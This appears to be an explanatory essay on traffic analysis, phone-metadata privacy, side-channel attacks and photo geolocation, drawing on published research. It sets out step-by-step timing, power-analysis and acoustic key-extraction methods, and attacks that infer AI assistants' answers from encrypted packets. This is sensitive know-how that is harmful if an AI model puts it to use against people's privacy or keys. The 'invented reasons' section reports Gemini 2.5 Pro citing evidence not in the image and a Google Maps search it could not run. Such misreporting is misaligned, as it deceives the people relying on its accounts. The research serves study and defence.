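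The first sign of mobilisation was a set of new, secret call signs in February. In March the main stations at Tokyo and Sasebo suddenly sounded clumsy because inexperienced operators had taken over. By mid-June the listeners on Guam could describe the organisation of the whole navy, including a new Fourth Fleet made up of reserve ships. The Japanese had assigned the secret call signs in an order that followed the structure of the fleet, so once Wenger had worked out those of one submarine squadron, the rest made more sense.

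Wenger's men also had organisation lists, geographical data, earlier intercepts and reports from the American naval attaché in Tokyo. Whitlock (1995), in *The Silent War against the Japanese Navy*, says that Wenger spent six months on a 115-page report identifying individual ships and commands. Washington tried to decrypt the same messages, and three years later the Navy had recovered enough of the new code to confirm that the report was essentially accurate. The decrypts were a good independent check because Wenger had not used them.

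Whitlock, a former Navy analyst, also describes an inference made in 1941 from a single short message that nobody could read. Its odd combination of addresses made an analyst on Corregidor, in the Philippines, suspect that some destroyers were leaving Taiwan for the Palau islands. His lieutenant doubted it, because Japanese ships normally went there by way of Saipan or Truk. Two days later a patrol aircraft found three Japanese destroyers east of Manila, heading towards Palau. This persuaded the analysts that they could sometimes predict what the enemy intended, although one success doesn't show how often such guesses failed.

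Later successes were on a larger scale. A wartime instalment of *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis* reports that analysts located every Japanese army division south of Manchuria when the Americans could read few or none of the army's messages. Before the Battle of Midway, naval intelligence estimated that about 300 Japanese ships were gathering around Truk. The Japanese later gave the number as 280. Whitlock reports that fewer than 50 of those ships ever appeared in decrypted messages.

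Careful operators could make the method much less useful. In 1934 the Japanese fleet began assigning secret call signs at random and changing them at least monthly. By 1936 the Americans were relying mainly on mistakes, such as an operator using his ship's ordinary call sign among the secret ones. *German Radio Intelligence* recounts that in 1940 the Germans easily intercepted a British coastal network because its call signs and frequencies never changed, but its operators were so disciplined that the Germans learned almost nothing of tactical use.

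### Six carriers that seemed to stay at home

In November 1941 six Japanese aircraft carriers set out to attack Pearl Harbor. Hanyok (2008), in *Catching the Fox Unaware*, reconstructs how Japan hid them. Crews enforced radio silence by removing fuses from transmitters and slipping paper between the contacts of Morse keys. But the carriers had just finished weeks of training with heavy radio traffic, and the planners feared that the Americans would notice a sudden silence and guess that the ships were moving.

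They therefore sent the carriers' regular radio operators to naval bases in Japan, where the operators kept transmitting under the ships' old call signs. Other aircraft moved to the empty training airfields and kept up the usual radio traffic as if the carriers were still there.

At Cavite, in the Philippines, American listeners heard an operator from the flagship *Akagi*, whom they recognized by his "fist", his distinctive way of sending Morse code. He used the *Akagi*'s call sign, and the bearing of his signal pointed to Japan. Japan could fake all three clues by moving one man, so they were not independent. Anyone who added up their weights of evidence as if they were would have been far too confident that the ship was in Japan.

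The bearings were also weaker evidence than they seemed. A single station can measure a direction but not a distance, and the bases at Sasebo and Kure, nearly 200 miles apart, lie in almost the same direction from Cavite. On 22 November Cavite measured a bearing of 28 degrees for the *Akagi* and placed it at Sasebo. Two days later it measured the same bearing and placed the ship at Kure. The *Akagi* was actually in a remote bay in the Kuril Islands, far to the north-east.

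The Americans obtained fewer than a dozen such bearings, and by 2 December they recorded a "complete blank" on the carriers in a daily summary. This caused little alarm. Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said later that there had been seven similar gaps in six months, so another one was weak evidence of anything unusual. From years of Japanese exercises, his intelligence officers also expected the carriers to wait in home waters for a decisive battle. That had been the Japanese plan until Admiral Yamamoto changed it early in 1941. The officers' expectation was so strong that a few faked transmissions were enough to mislead them.

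No other source could correct the mistake. Japan kept attachés and journalists away from its naval bases, and the Americans had too few aircraft to look for themselves. On the morning of the attack, the Secretary of State had a report that still placed all six carriers in Sasebo or Kure.

Two of the intelligence officers in Hawaii, Joseph Rochefort and Edwin Layton, later denied that false signals had fooled them. Hanyok replies that they did not question a single intercept or bearing in anything they wrote before the attack. His reply is convincing, though the officers' assumptions about Japanese strategy probably misled them more than the signals did. Whitlock points out that in the same weeks American analysts correctly reported two task forces approaching the Philippines and described their composition in detail.

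### What a phone bill reveals

A phone company records who called whom, when, for how long and through which antenna. These records, called metadata, are easier to use than wartime radio logs because people rarely change their numbers and almost never send false traffic.

In *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016), Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell collected logs from more than 800 volunteers who had installed an Android app. The logs covered about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, but not their content. To find out whose numbers these were, the researchers ran automatic searches of Yelp, Google Places and Facebook, which identified about a third of the numbers they tried.

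One volunteer received a long call from a hospital's cardiology group, spoke briefly to a medical laboratory, took short calls from a pharmacy and called the hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The researchers inferred that this person had a heart arrhythmia, and public sources confirmed it. Another volunteer had contacted several neurology practices and the hotline for a drug used only for relapsing multiple sclerosis. The researchers did not check the inference that this person had the disease, because they thought the matter too sensitive to ask about. The caller could have been looking after a relative.

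If the researchers knew that a volunteer had a partner, they could also often identify the partner as the person the volunteer called or texted most. Most of the information for the medical inferences came from the directories, because the hotline's number is meaningless to anyone who doesn't know whose it is.

### Unique but nameless

Location records can single people out even without a directory. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people in a small European country. Each record gave the hour and the nearest of about 6,500 antennas. For 95 percent of people, four records picked at random from their history were enough to distinguish them, because no one else's history contained the same four places and hours.

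Picking out one person in 1.5 million takes 20.5 bits of information. The phones connected about 114 times a month on average, so a typical antenna recorded roughly 36 people in an hour. A record of one place and hour therefore narrows 1.5 million candidates to a few dozen, or more at a busy antenna. Two records singled out only somewhat more than half of the people, because neighbours and colleagues tend to be at the same antennas at the same time. If people moved about independently, two records would nearly always be enough to identify someone.

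Finding a particular person in the records is harder than this result may suggest. At 114 connections a month, a phone leaves a trace in at most about one hour in six, so someone who saw a colleague in a café at noon on Tuesday will often find no matching record. The study avoided this problem by drawing its four points from the records themselves, so they were certain to match.

Huandong Wang and colleagues tested a more realistic attack in *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories* (2018). They tried to match the movements of about 2.2 million mobile users with places that tens of thousands of the same people had posted on a social network or a review site. Seven published methods did far worse than the theory of uniqueness suggested, because the times and places often differed slightly between sources and most people posted too rarely. New methods that allowed for these mismatches did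 better.

Population size is another possible limit. After de Montjoye and others published a similar result for credit-card purchases, David Sánchez, Sergio Martínez and Josep Domingo-Ferrer objected in *Science* in 2016 that a person who is unique in a sample may not be unique in the whole population. That is a sound objection to naming anyone from a partial list, such as a voter roll that omits people, but it is weaker when the list is complete. Ali Farzanehfar, Florimond Houssiau and de Montjoye estimated in 2021 that four points would still single out 93 percent of people in a location dataset covering 60 million. Singling out one person in a population 40 times larger requires only 5.3 more bits of information.

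In every case a name has to come from a second source, as it did when Latanya Sweeney matched hospital records to voter rolls. For location data, records as ordinary as a property register and a staff list may be enough to identify the owner of a phone that is at one address at night and another during the working day.

### Encrypted web pages and AI assistants

Encryption hides the contents of a web page but usually not the amount of data or when it arrives. Each page loads its own set of text, images and scripts, so it produces a characteristic series of packets, the small blocks of data sent over the internet. In website fingerprinting, an eavesdropper visits a list of sites, records these patterns and trains a program to recognise them in somebody else's traffic. A device's timing and power use can reveal secret information in a similar way.

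Website fingerprinting, which identifies the sites people visit from patterns in their traffic, works even on Tor. Tor hides users' destinations and sends data in blocks of equal size, but the number, direction and timing of the blocks still vary. Accuracy falls sharply as the attacker watches for more sites. Giovanni Cherubin, Rob Jansen and Carmela Troncoso used real Tor traffic in *Online Website Fingerprinting* (2022) and found that an attacker watching for five popular sites could be more than 95 percent accurate. Accuracy stayed below 80 percent with 25 sites and below 60 percent with 100.

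AI assistants created a new version of this leak. They write answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many services sent each token in its own packet as soon as it was ready. Encryption adds a fixed amount to each packet's size, so an eavesdropper can subtract that amount to get the number of characters in the token. An answer that begins "You should see a doctor" reveals lengths of 3, 6, 3, 1 and 6, not counting spaces.

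Many sentences fit those lengths. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess the most likely one, using the sentences it had already recovered as context for the next. Assistants use stock phrases, especially at the start of an answer, and these helped the model much as routine openings helped the codebreakers at Bletchley. The model accurately reconstructed 29 percent of the answers and correctly inferred the topic of 55 percent. Some companies then began padding their packets or sending several tokens together.

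Grouping tokens hides their individual lengths, but *Whisper Leak* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft, showed that it does not hide the topic. Their attack uses the whole series of packet sizes and the time between packets to decide whether a user has asked about one chosen subject, without trying to recover the words. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and mixed the resulting traffic with traffic from about 11,700 unrelated questions. Across 28 language models, their classifiers often scored above 98 percent on a standard measure that accounts for both missed targets and false alarms.

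A score like that can mislead when the target is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, and a detector catches 99 percent of these while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. In a million conversations, it will flag 99 of the 100 real ones and 9,999 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is right. In bits, the prior log-odds are −13.3 and an alarm adds 6.6, leaving −6.7.

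The researchers knew this and set their detector to raise an alarm only at very high confidence. For many of the models, they reported that every alarm would be correct even at one target in 10,000, though the detector would miss 80 to 95 percent of the targets. Their test was too small to establish this. Even if they had tried the detector on all 11,700 unrelated questions with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,900, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, false alarms would outnumber correct ones by at least twelve to one. The attack clearly extracts information from encrypted traffic, but an eavesdropper who acted on one alarm could easily accuse the wrong person. Someone who watched the same user for weeks could combine many alarms and would have stronger evidence.

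The researchers tested three defences: adding random padding to the packets, grouping tokens, and inserting dummy packets. Each weakened the attack, but none stopped it. After the researchers warned the companies, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral added text of random length to their streamed answers. A service could remove nearly all of the leak by waiting until an answer was complete and padding it to one of a few standard sizes, but users would have to wait longer for the first word. It could also send packets of equal size at a steady rate, whether or not it had text to send, but this would use much more bandwidth.

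## How do machines give away secrets through time, power and sound?

An eavesdropper on a network learns almost nothing from encrypted packets of equal size that arrive at a steady rate. But the computer that encrypts them takes time, draws power and makes faint noises. If any of these varies with the secret the computer is handling, it is a side channel. An attacker who can measure it may recover the key without solving the mathematical problem that protects it.

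### One extra multiplication

RSA deciphers a message by raising it to a secret power and taking the remainder after division by a public number. In practice, the secret power is hundreds of digits long, so the computer cannot multiply the message by itself that many times. Instead, it uses a shortcut called repeated squaring. It starts with a result of 1 and reads the binary digits of the secret power from left to right. If a digit is 1, it multiplies the result by the message. After every digit except the last, it squares the result.

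The calculation below uses a message of 5, a public number of 33 and a secret power of 13, which is 1101 in binary. Each arrow points to the remainder after division by 33.

| Digit of the secret power | Multiply by the message | Square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5² = 25 |
| 1 | 25 × 5 = 125 → 26 | 26² = 676 → 16 |
| 0 | skip | 16² = 256 → 25 |
| 1 | 25 × 5 = 125 → 26 | stop |

The computer skips a multiplication at each 0 in the secret power, so a power with more 1s takes longer. The total time therefore shows roughly how many 1s there are. For a random power of 256 binary digits, this reveals only about 5 bits of information, but timing can reveal more.

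In 1996, Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that measuring how long a computer takes to perform operations with a secret key can reveal the whole secret exponent. The time for each multiplication depends slightly on the numbers involved, for example because computing some remainders takes an extra subtraction. An attacker who knows the messages and the software can predict these differences.

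1. The attacker records how long the computer takes to process many different messages with the same key.
2. Suppose the attacker already knows the first few digits of the secret power. For each message, they repeat the calculation up to that point and predict how long the next step would take if the next digit were 1, and if it were 0.
3. They subtract each prediction from the measured times. The right guess removes some of the variation between messages, so the remaining times lie closer together. A wrong guess subtracts numbers unrelated to what the computer did, which spreads the times further apart.
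4. They keep the guess that gives the smaller spread and go on to the next digit, using the same measurements again.

Kocher tried this on a 120-megahertz Pentium computer. One multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12, and the whole calculation took about 420,000, with a standard deviation of 235. His software handled the digits in pairs, which meant 128 steps with four possible guesses at each. By his formula, subtracting the time for a correct guess at the first step should reduce the standard deviation from 235 to about 234, and subtracting the time for a wrong one should raise it to about 236. A sample of 250 timings is too small to measure a standard deviation that precisely, but both guesses use the same sample, so most of the random error cancels when they are compared.

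He predicted that with 250 timings, the right guess would beat a given wrong one 84 percent of the time. In his experiment, the right guess won 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88.5 percent. However, he describes 20 groups of timings and 127 positions, which should make 2,540 trials. If 2,450 is a slip, the true rate was 85.4 percent, closer to his prediction. With 2,500 timings, the formula gives 99.9 percent.

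By a rough calculation, each timing gives on average 0.01 bits of evidence for the right guess over a wrong one. That is about as little as each symbol gave Bletchley about the wheels of Tunny, the German teleprinter cipher. The attack works because the attacker has many timings and can reuse them for every digit. After a wrong digit, all later predictions are unrelated to the measured times, so no guess reduces the spread and the attacker knows to go back and correct the mistake.

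### Averaging away the noise

A chip's power use depends on what it is doing. To measure it, an attacker puts a small resistor in the supply line and records the current thousands or millions of times a second, which gives a graph called a trace. If a chip raises a number to a secret exponent by squaring and multiplying, and the two operations draw visibly different amounts of power, the attacker can read the exponent's digits from a single trace. DES, an old US standard cipher, scrambles its data in 16 rounds, and *DES and Differential Power Analysis* (1999) shows a smart card's trace in which all 16 are clearly visible.

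The effect of a single bit of data on a device's power consumption is usually too small to see. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) explained how to find it. In each round, the DES cipher looks up values in eight tables, and six bits of the key help choose the entry in each table. The attack deals with one table at a time.

1. The attacker records the traces and ciphertexts of many encryptions with the same key.
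2. They guess the six key bits for one table. There are 64 possibilities.
3. For each ciphertext, they use the guess to calculate one bit that the chip must have handled shortly before it finished.
4. They put the traces for which this bit is 1 in one pile and the rest in another, average each pile, and subtract one average from the other.

If the guess is wrong, the calculated bit matches the real one only about half the time. The piles are practically random, and the difference between their averages shrinks towards zero. If the guess is right, the chip was handling a 1 in every trace in the first pile and a 0 in every trace in the second, so the difference spikes each time the chip used that bit.

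Testing 64 guesses for each of eight tables takes 512 tests, whereas testing every combination of those 48 key bits would take about 281 trillion. Finding the remaining 8 bits takes at most 256 more tries.

Kocher and colleagues measured a spike of about 40 microamps, several times smaller than the random variation between traces. Suppose that variation has a standard deviation of 200 microamps. With *m* traces, half in each pile, the random error in the difference is 2 × 200/√*m*. A trace might have 5,000 points, and there are 63 wrong guesses, so chance has 315,000 opportunities to produce a false spike of 40 microamps:

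| Traces | Random error (microamps) | Real spike ÷ random error | Expected false spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 1 | about 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 3.2 | about 500 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10 | practically none |

The last column treats the points as independent, which isn't quite true, but it shows how suddenly the right answer emerges. An attacker who searched every point would find hundreds of equally convincing wrong answers with 1,000 traces, but probably none with 2,500. Real devices vary, and in one of the 1999 tests the right guess already stood out clearly at 1,000. The attacker can also repeat the test with the table's three other output bits and check the finished key by deciphering a message.

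Recovering one short key can take a lot of data. An example in the original announcement, *Differential Power Analysis* (1998), uses 1,000 encryptions with 100,000 measurements each, or 100 million measurements for a 56-bit key.

The attacker needs an exact description of DES, which is public, but hardly any knowledge of the chip, because the spike shows when the chip handled the bit. Kocher and colleagues extracted keys from almost 50 different products with power analysis. An attacker who knows more about the chip can succeed with fewer traces. One variant uses templates, which are statistical profiles of a device's behaviour that the attacker usually makes beforehand on a similar device. This variant found DES keys in fewer than 15 traces from most smart cards, but that count excludes the measurements used to make the templates, which would account for most of the data.

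### A tapped telephone and a whining laptop

Spies used sound against cipher machines long before these papers. In 1956, the year of the Suez Crisis, the Egyptian embassy in London used a Hagelin, a mechanical cipher machine whose wheels a clerk had to turn to secret positions. Peter Wright, a scientist at the British security service MI5, wrote that MI5 and GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, listened through a telephone tap and counted the clicks as the clerk set the wheels. *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (Genkin, Shamir and Tromer, 2013) summarises his account.

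The Hagelin C-52, a model of that period, had six wheels with between 25 and 47 positions each. If the embassy's machine was similar, learning one wheel's position gave about 5 bits of information, and learning all six gave about 30. The clicks alone would not have been enough, because the machine's pins and movable bars were also part of the key. But the listeners knew how a Hagelin worked, and they had a good way to test possible settings, because wrong ones would have produced gibberish.

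Outsiders have less evidence. Chikara Hashimoto's history of British intelligence in the Middle East, quoted in *Book Review* (2023), describes a joint MI5 and GCHQ operation that "enabled us to read" the embassy's cipher throughout the crisis. The word "us" suggests that the line comes from a participant, quite possibly Wright himself, so it may not be independent support. Crypto Museum's *Peter Wright* gives the operation's codename, ENGULF, but also a reason to be cautious about Wright's account. He believed that the Americans had not understood a Soviet bug he examined in 1952, but FBI files released decades later show that they had. The museum thinks they probably kept this from him, which would make him mistaken but not dishonest.

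Some of a laptop's electronic components vibrate as the processor's demand for power changes, which can cause a faint whine. Genkin and colleagues used that whine to recover 4,096-bit RSA keys. A processor carries out billions of steps a second, too fast for any microphone to pick out a single step. The phone they used could record useful sound only up to about 24,000 cycles a second.

They got round this by choosing what the laptop deciphered. Their target was one of the two secret primes that multiply to make the public number, and they found its binary digits from left to right by testing whether it was larger or smaller than numbers they chose. For each digit, they had the laptop decipher a number made up of the digits they already knew, then a 0, then a long run of 1s. If this number was smaller than the prime, the software used it unchanged. The run of 1s then produced many zeros inside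 the multiplication routine, and the software skipped them. If the number was larger, the software first took a remainder, which scrambled the digits and left few zeros to skip. For the early digits, this difference occurred 172,032 times in a single decryption and changed the sound for hundreds of milliseconds, long enough for a phone to record.

An attacker could deliver the chosen numbers in encrypted emails, because a popular mail plug-in deciphered them automatically. On one laptop the attack took about an hour, at about 3.5 seconds for each of the first 1,024 digits of the prime. The attackers could then calculate the remaining digits using known mathematics. With some laptop models, a phone could record the sound from about 30 centimetres away, and a sensitive microphone with a parabolic reflector could record it from 4 metres.

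If the attackers misheard a digit, all the later ones seemed to be the same. A random prime is unlikely to contain 20 identical digits in a row, so when they saw such a run they went back and tried again. At the end, they could confirm the prime by dividing the public number by it, because only a correct prime divides that number exactly. The public number already determined the primes, but no computer could have finished calculating them from it without the help of the sound.

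### Speech from a crisp packet

Sound makes nearby objects vibrate, and a camera can record the vibration. In *The Visual Microphone* (2014), Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues filmed a crisp packet through soundproof glass while someone near it recited "Mary had a little lamb". They recovered noisy but comprehensible speech from the silent video.

In the tests, sound moved light objects by about a thousandth of a millimetre, which was usually between a hundredth and a thousandth of a pixel on the video. A movement that small slightly changes the brightness of pixels along every edge and crease. The program estimated the movement at each point, then averaged the estimates for the whole object, giving more weight to areas with strong patterns. The film shot through the glass had 192,000 pixels in each frame, so by the square-root rule, averaging could reduce the random error by a factor of up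 to about 440. At about 4,000 frames a second, the film provided about 768 million pixel readings for every second of speech.

The researchers could recover sound without a model of the crisp packet, although calibrating it with a known sound usually improved the recording. The method needed favourable conditions. Most of the test sounds were at least as loud as an actor's stage voice, the cameras were usually within 2 metres, and a brick gave almost no signal. An ordinary 60-frame-per-second camera can partly replace the high-speed one because its sensor reads each frame row by row, so each row gives a separate measurement of the movement.

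A famous nursery rhyme is an easy test of whether speech is comprehensible, because almost any English speaker knows which word comes next and can follow it through a lot of noise. The researchers also used less familiar sentences, including one about a dark suit and greasy wash water, and compared the results with the original recordings. This was a good independent check, though a real eavesdropper would not have the originals. On an intelligibility scale from 0 to 1, their method averaged 0.69 over six recordings. A laser instrument designed to measure vibration averaged 0.73, but it needed reflective tape on the packet.

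### Noise, blinding and masking

Designers can defend against timing attacks by adding noise, but they need a lot of it because attackers can average it out over many timings. In Kocher's example, an attacker can break a device with 1,000 timings when its running times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second makes the noise 100 times larger, so the attacker needs 100² times as many timings, or 10 million. The delays also make the device several seconds slower each time. Ten million timings is more than most attackers could collect, but it is only about 2²³, and cipher designers want an attack to take around 2¹²⁸ steps.

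Constant-time code is designed to remove the timing signal by taking the same time whatever the secret is, but this is hard to achieve. In the RSA example, a programmer could make the computer always do the multiplication and throw away the result when the digit is 0. Kocher warned that this is not enough, because the later steps still take slightly different times depending on the numbers. Compilers and memory caches can also bring back timing differences that the programmer removed.

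A defence against one side channel can make another easier to exploit. The developers of GnuPG, the encryption program that Genkin and colleagues attacked, had recently made it always multiply, to stop an attack that used the processor's cache. The change doubled the number of multiplications and made their rhythm more regular, which made the acoustic attack easier. Running other software at the same time failed to hide the sound and lowered its frequency from about 35–38 kilohertz to 32–35, where microphones are more sensitive.

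Blinding works better because it stops the attacker from predicting the computer's calculations. Before deciphering a message, the computer multiplies it by a disguised random number, then removes that number's effect from the result, so the answer is unchanged. The attacker may still measure as precisely as before, but no longer knows which numbers the computer is working on, and so has nothing to compare the measurements with. Kocher proposed this defence in 1996. It also stops the acoustic attack, although a listener can still tell one key from another by its sound.

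Masking applies a similar idea to power use. The chip splits each secret bit into two random bits that are equal if the secret is 0 and different if it is 1. Each random bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so sorting traces by the secret bit no longer produces a spike from either one. The attacker has to combine measurements from the moments when the chip handles each random bit. In the example above, a bit moves the current 20 microamps above or below its average, which is a tenth of the noise. Multiplying two such readings gives a signal a hundredth of the noise, so the attacker needs about 100 times as many traces. Splitting the secret into three parts multiplies the number by about 100 again. Masking therefore uses noise much more efficiently than random delays do, but it gives little protection if there is hardly any noise.

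Most of these attacks rely on the device reusing the same key. Kocher and colleagues suggested replacing the key after each transaction with one calculated from it by a function that makes the attacker's partial knowledge useless. The attacker can then no longer average traces from different transactions. In the example above, one reading supplies about 0.03 bits of evidence, on average, about the bit the chip is handling. A better analyst could not get more from that reading, but could use more points from the same trace.

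## How are photographs and anonymous writing traced to a place or a person?

The background of a photograph may unintentionally show where it was taken. Some phones also record the coordinates in the file, though many websites remove them. Geolocation means working out the place from the picture itself.

The amount of information needed to locate a photograph depends on how precise the location has to be. There are about 195 countries, so identifying the right country takes at most 7.6 bits. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, and if a photograph were equally likely to come from anywhere on land, locating it to within 1 kilometre would take 25.5 bits. Real photographs cluster in towns and along roads, which lowers that figure somewhat.

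### A roof, some trees and a signpost

In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a Street View image and mark on a map where they think it is. According to Georgia Tech, where he is a student, the 2025 world champion Radu Casapu worked out the location of a country road from a picture. A distant house had white walls and a red hipped roof, which suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which narrowed it to northern Portugal or Galicia, in north-west Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, a type common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly chose Galicia.

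None of these clues would have been enough alone. Eucalyptus, for example, also grows in Australia and California. Casapu usually starts with roads and electricity poles, which tend to be the same throughout a country, then uses plants, landscape and buildings to find the region.

Investigators usually need the exact spot, so they also match the picture to a map. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by fact-checkers at the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), describes comparing landmarks, road layouts and landforms with satellite maps to get the coordinates. If a lamp post stands directly in front of a church tower in the photograph, a straight line through the two on the satellite image also passes through the camera's position. A second pair of aligned objects gives another line, and the camera was where the lines cross.

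Skylines help too, because the spacing of the peaks changes as the viewer moves. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) includes the reasoning of an expert who was certain that a scene was in Argentina, probably in the Córdoba mountains. The expert compared the angles of the ridge and the road, and found that Provincial Route 1 in San Luis fitted well. The paper also mentions a much older case, in which Frederick Cook claimed the first ascent of Denali, in Alaska, in 1906 and offered a photograph of the summit. Half a century later, Bradford Washburn showed that Cook had taken the photograph on a different mountain.

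### What a shadow says about latitude

Suppose a 1-metre post casts a 1.73-metre shadow on level ground. The sun's height above the horizon is the angle whose tangent is 1/1.73, which is 30 degrees. If it is noon and the sun is due south:

latitude = 90° − sun's height + declination

The sun's declination is the latitude where it is directly overhead at noon, and it changes with the date. On an equinox it is zero, so the post is at 60 degrees north, about the same latitude as Oslo and Shetland. If the noon shadow points south instead of north, the post is at 60 degrees south, a latitude that crosses only open sea.

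The date matters because the declination moves between 23.4 degrees north in June and 23.4 degrees south in December. At noon on the December solstice, the same shadow would mean the post was at 36.6 degrees north, near Málaga. On the June solstice, it would mean the post was at 83.4 degrees north, at the northern tip of Greenland.

The time matters just as much. On an equinox, the same 30-degree sun gives these latitudes:

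| Hours before or after solar noon | Latitude |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60° |
| 2 | 54.7° |
| 3 | 45° |
| 4 | 0° |

Solar noon, when the sun is highest, can be hours away from noon on the clock. In Galicia it comes at about half past two on a summer afternoon. Its clock time also depends on longitude, which the investigator may not know. If the photograph has a date and a reliable timestamp, and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, the camera was somewhere on a huge circle, 60 degrees of arc from the point where the sun was overhead. If something in the picture also shows which way is north, the compass direction of the shadow shows where on the circle the camera was.

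*Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a 2025 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, reprints a long prompt that the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote for OpenAI's o3 model. The prompt includes the noon formula, allows for a range of possible dates and suggests a margin of error of 0.5 to 1 degree, where 1 degree is about 111 kilometres. It has no instruction about the time of day, though in the example above an error of three hours would put the estimate off by 15 degrees.

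### How good the programs have become

*PIGEON* (Haas, 2024) describes a program trained on Street View images that placed 40.4 percent of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the true location and beat a top professional GeoGuessr player in all six games. In April 2025 o3, a general-purpose model, narrowly beat the strong player Sam Patterson on points, although it was closer in only two of the five rounds (Willison, *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*). Patterson also put false coordinates in some image files, and o3 rejected a set that pointed to Bangkok because the scene looked Andean.

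The largest recent test is in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The company gave models 6,000 photographs from YFCC100M, a public collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr, without location tags or search tools.

| Model | Median error (km) | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 | 23.1% |
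| Claude Opus 5 | 181 | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weights) | 385 | 16.7% |

Anthropic concluded that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. Its figures for humans come from GeoGuessr duels, in which the top 0.01 percent of players had a median error of 151 kilometres. Those players saw different pictures, though, and could look and move around in them. People on holiday photograph famous places, which may be easier to recognise than a random stretch of road. The claim is plausible, but a fair comparison would need people to try the same 6,000 photographs as the models.

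One photograph showed a pub called the Stag's Head, which Mythos 5 correctly placed in Cape Town. A better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand misled Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which guessed Melbourne and Wellington.

*GeoRC* compares models and people more directly. Talreja and colleagues gave 500 GeoGuessr scenes to nine models, the newest from late 2025, and three expert players. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right country 91.2 percent of the time. Casapu scored 97.3 percent, another expert 96.7, and the third 90.0, slightly below Gemini. Georgia Tech's summary gives 90 percent for the best model and 96 for the experts. The experts' percentages appear to cover only the 150 scenes that all three attempted, while the models' appear to cover all 500. The experts also sometimes used a compass, which the models did not have. By July 2026 Casapu thought that perhaps only a handful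 of players could still beat the top models.

Scores also depend on how the test locations are chosen. In *Learning to Wander* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the correct country 95.8 percent of the time, but AI models had proposed all 1,047 locations and probably favoured familiar places. The size of the test matters too. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* tracks models on five GeoGuessr maps, awarding up to 5,000 points a guess. Most models were tested on about 100 images from the main map, and some expensive ones on as few as 20, so a few lucky guesses could change the order of models with similar scores.

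Bellingcat, a group of investigators who work from public sources, uses its own holiday photographs to test how well AI models can work out where a picture was taken. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports Bellingcat's second trial, in 2025. Google's AI Mode came first, and OpenAI's new GPT-5 did worse than the older o4-mini-high. Only AI Mode correctly located a picture of a Ferris wheel behind the dunes at Noordwijk, a Dutch resort. Many older models chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, although the one there stands on a pier.

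In October 2026 Bellingcat tested Anthropic's claim. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) found big improvements but concluded that humans remain key. Anthropic's own figures support that conclusion. Even its best model was more than 37 kilometres out on half the photographs, and an investigator has to know whether its estimate for a new photograph is one of the closer ones.

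### Right answers with invented reasons

An investigator can check a model's answer more easily if the reasons it gives are true, but often they aren't. In one *GeoRC* scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose Ukraine. It cited faint Cyrillic letters on a bus stop, but the researchers could not find these letters in the picture. It also claimed to have confirmed the exact spot by searching Google Maps, which it had no access to.

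The three experts wrote 800 explanations of how they had placed the scenes. Another language model scored the tested models' explanations from 0 to 100 by how closely their points matched an expert's. When one expert's explanation was compared with another's for the same scene, the average score was about 57. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the models, at 44, although it named the right country only 78 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43, and small open-weights models scored between 22 and 29. A language model that was told where each picture came from, and asked to make up an explanation without seeing it, scored 18, not far below the small models.

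A reason with a low score may still be true, because the model may have noticed clues that the expert left out. The experts often relied on tiny details, such as the dashes at the edge of a road, which are long in Norway and short in Sweden. Models tended to mention large objects or facts that are true almost anywhere, such as that the sky is blue.

James Hays, one of the researchers, noticed that the invented details often fit the correct country. He thinks the models recognise the place first and then produce evidence for it, some real and some made up. That would explain the pattern, because details invented to support a guess fit the correct country whenever the guess is right. People probably do this too. Casapu said that having to write down his reasons had made his practice more methodical.

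### Recognition or reasoning?

If Hays is right, the models' success comes mainly from a vast memory of labelled pictures. Yang and Deng (2026), in *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, take a similar view and propose giving models a written set of experts' rules. After testing o3, Alexander thought it used clues a person could understand, such as plants, rocks and the colour of the sky.

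The simplest kind of memorization would be of the particular photograph, and researchers can rule that out by testing a model on photographs that cannot have been in its training data. Anthropic repeated its test with pictures from after its models' training data ended and got a similar spread of errors. *From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 220 of the researchers' own unpublished photographs. o3 named the right city for 60.8 percent of them, compared with 42.0 percent of a public set of street scenes. The private photographs may have been easier, but o3 should have done worse on them if it had relied on memorized images.

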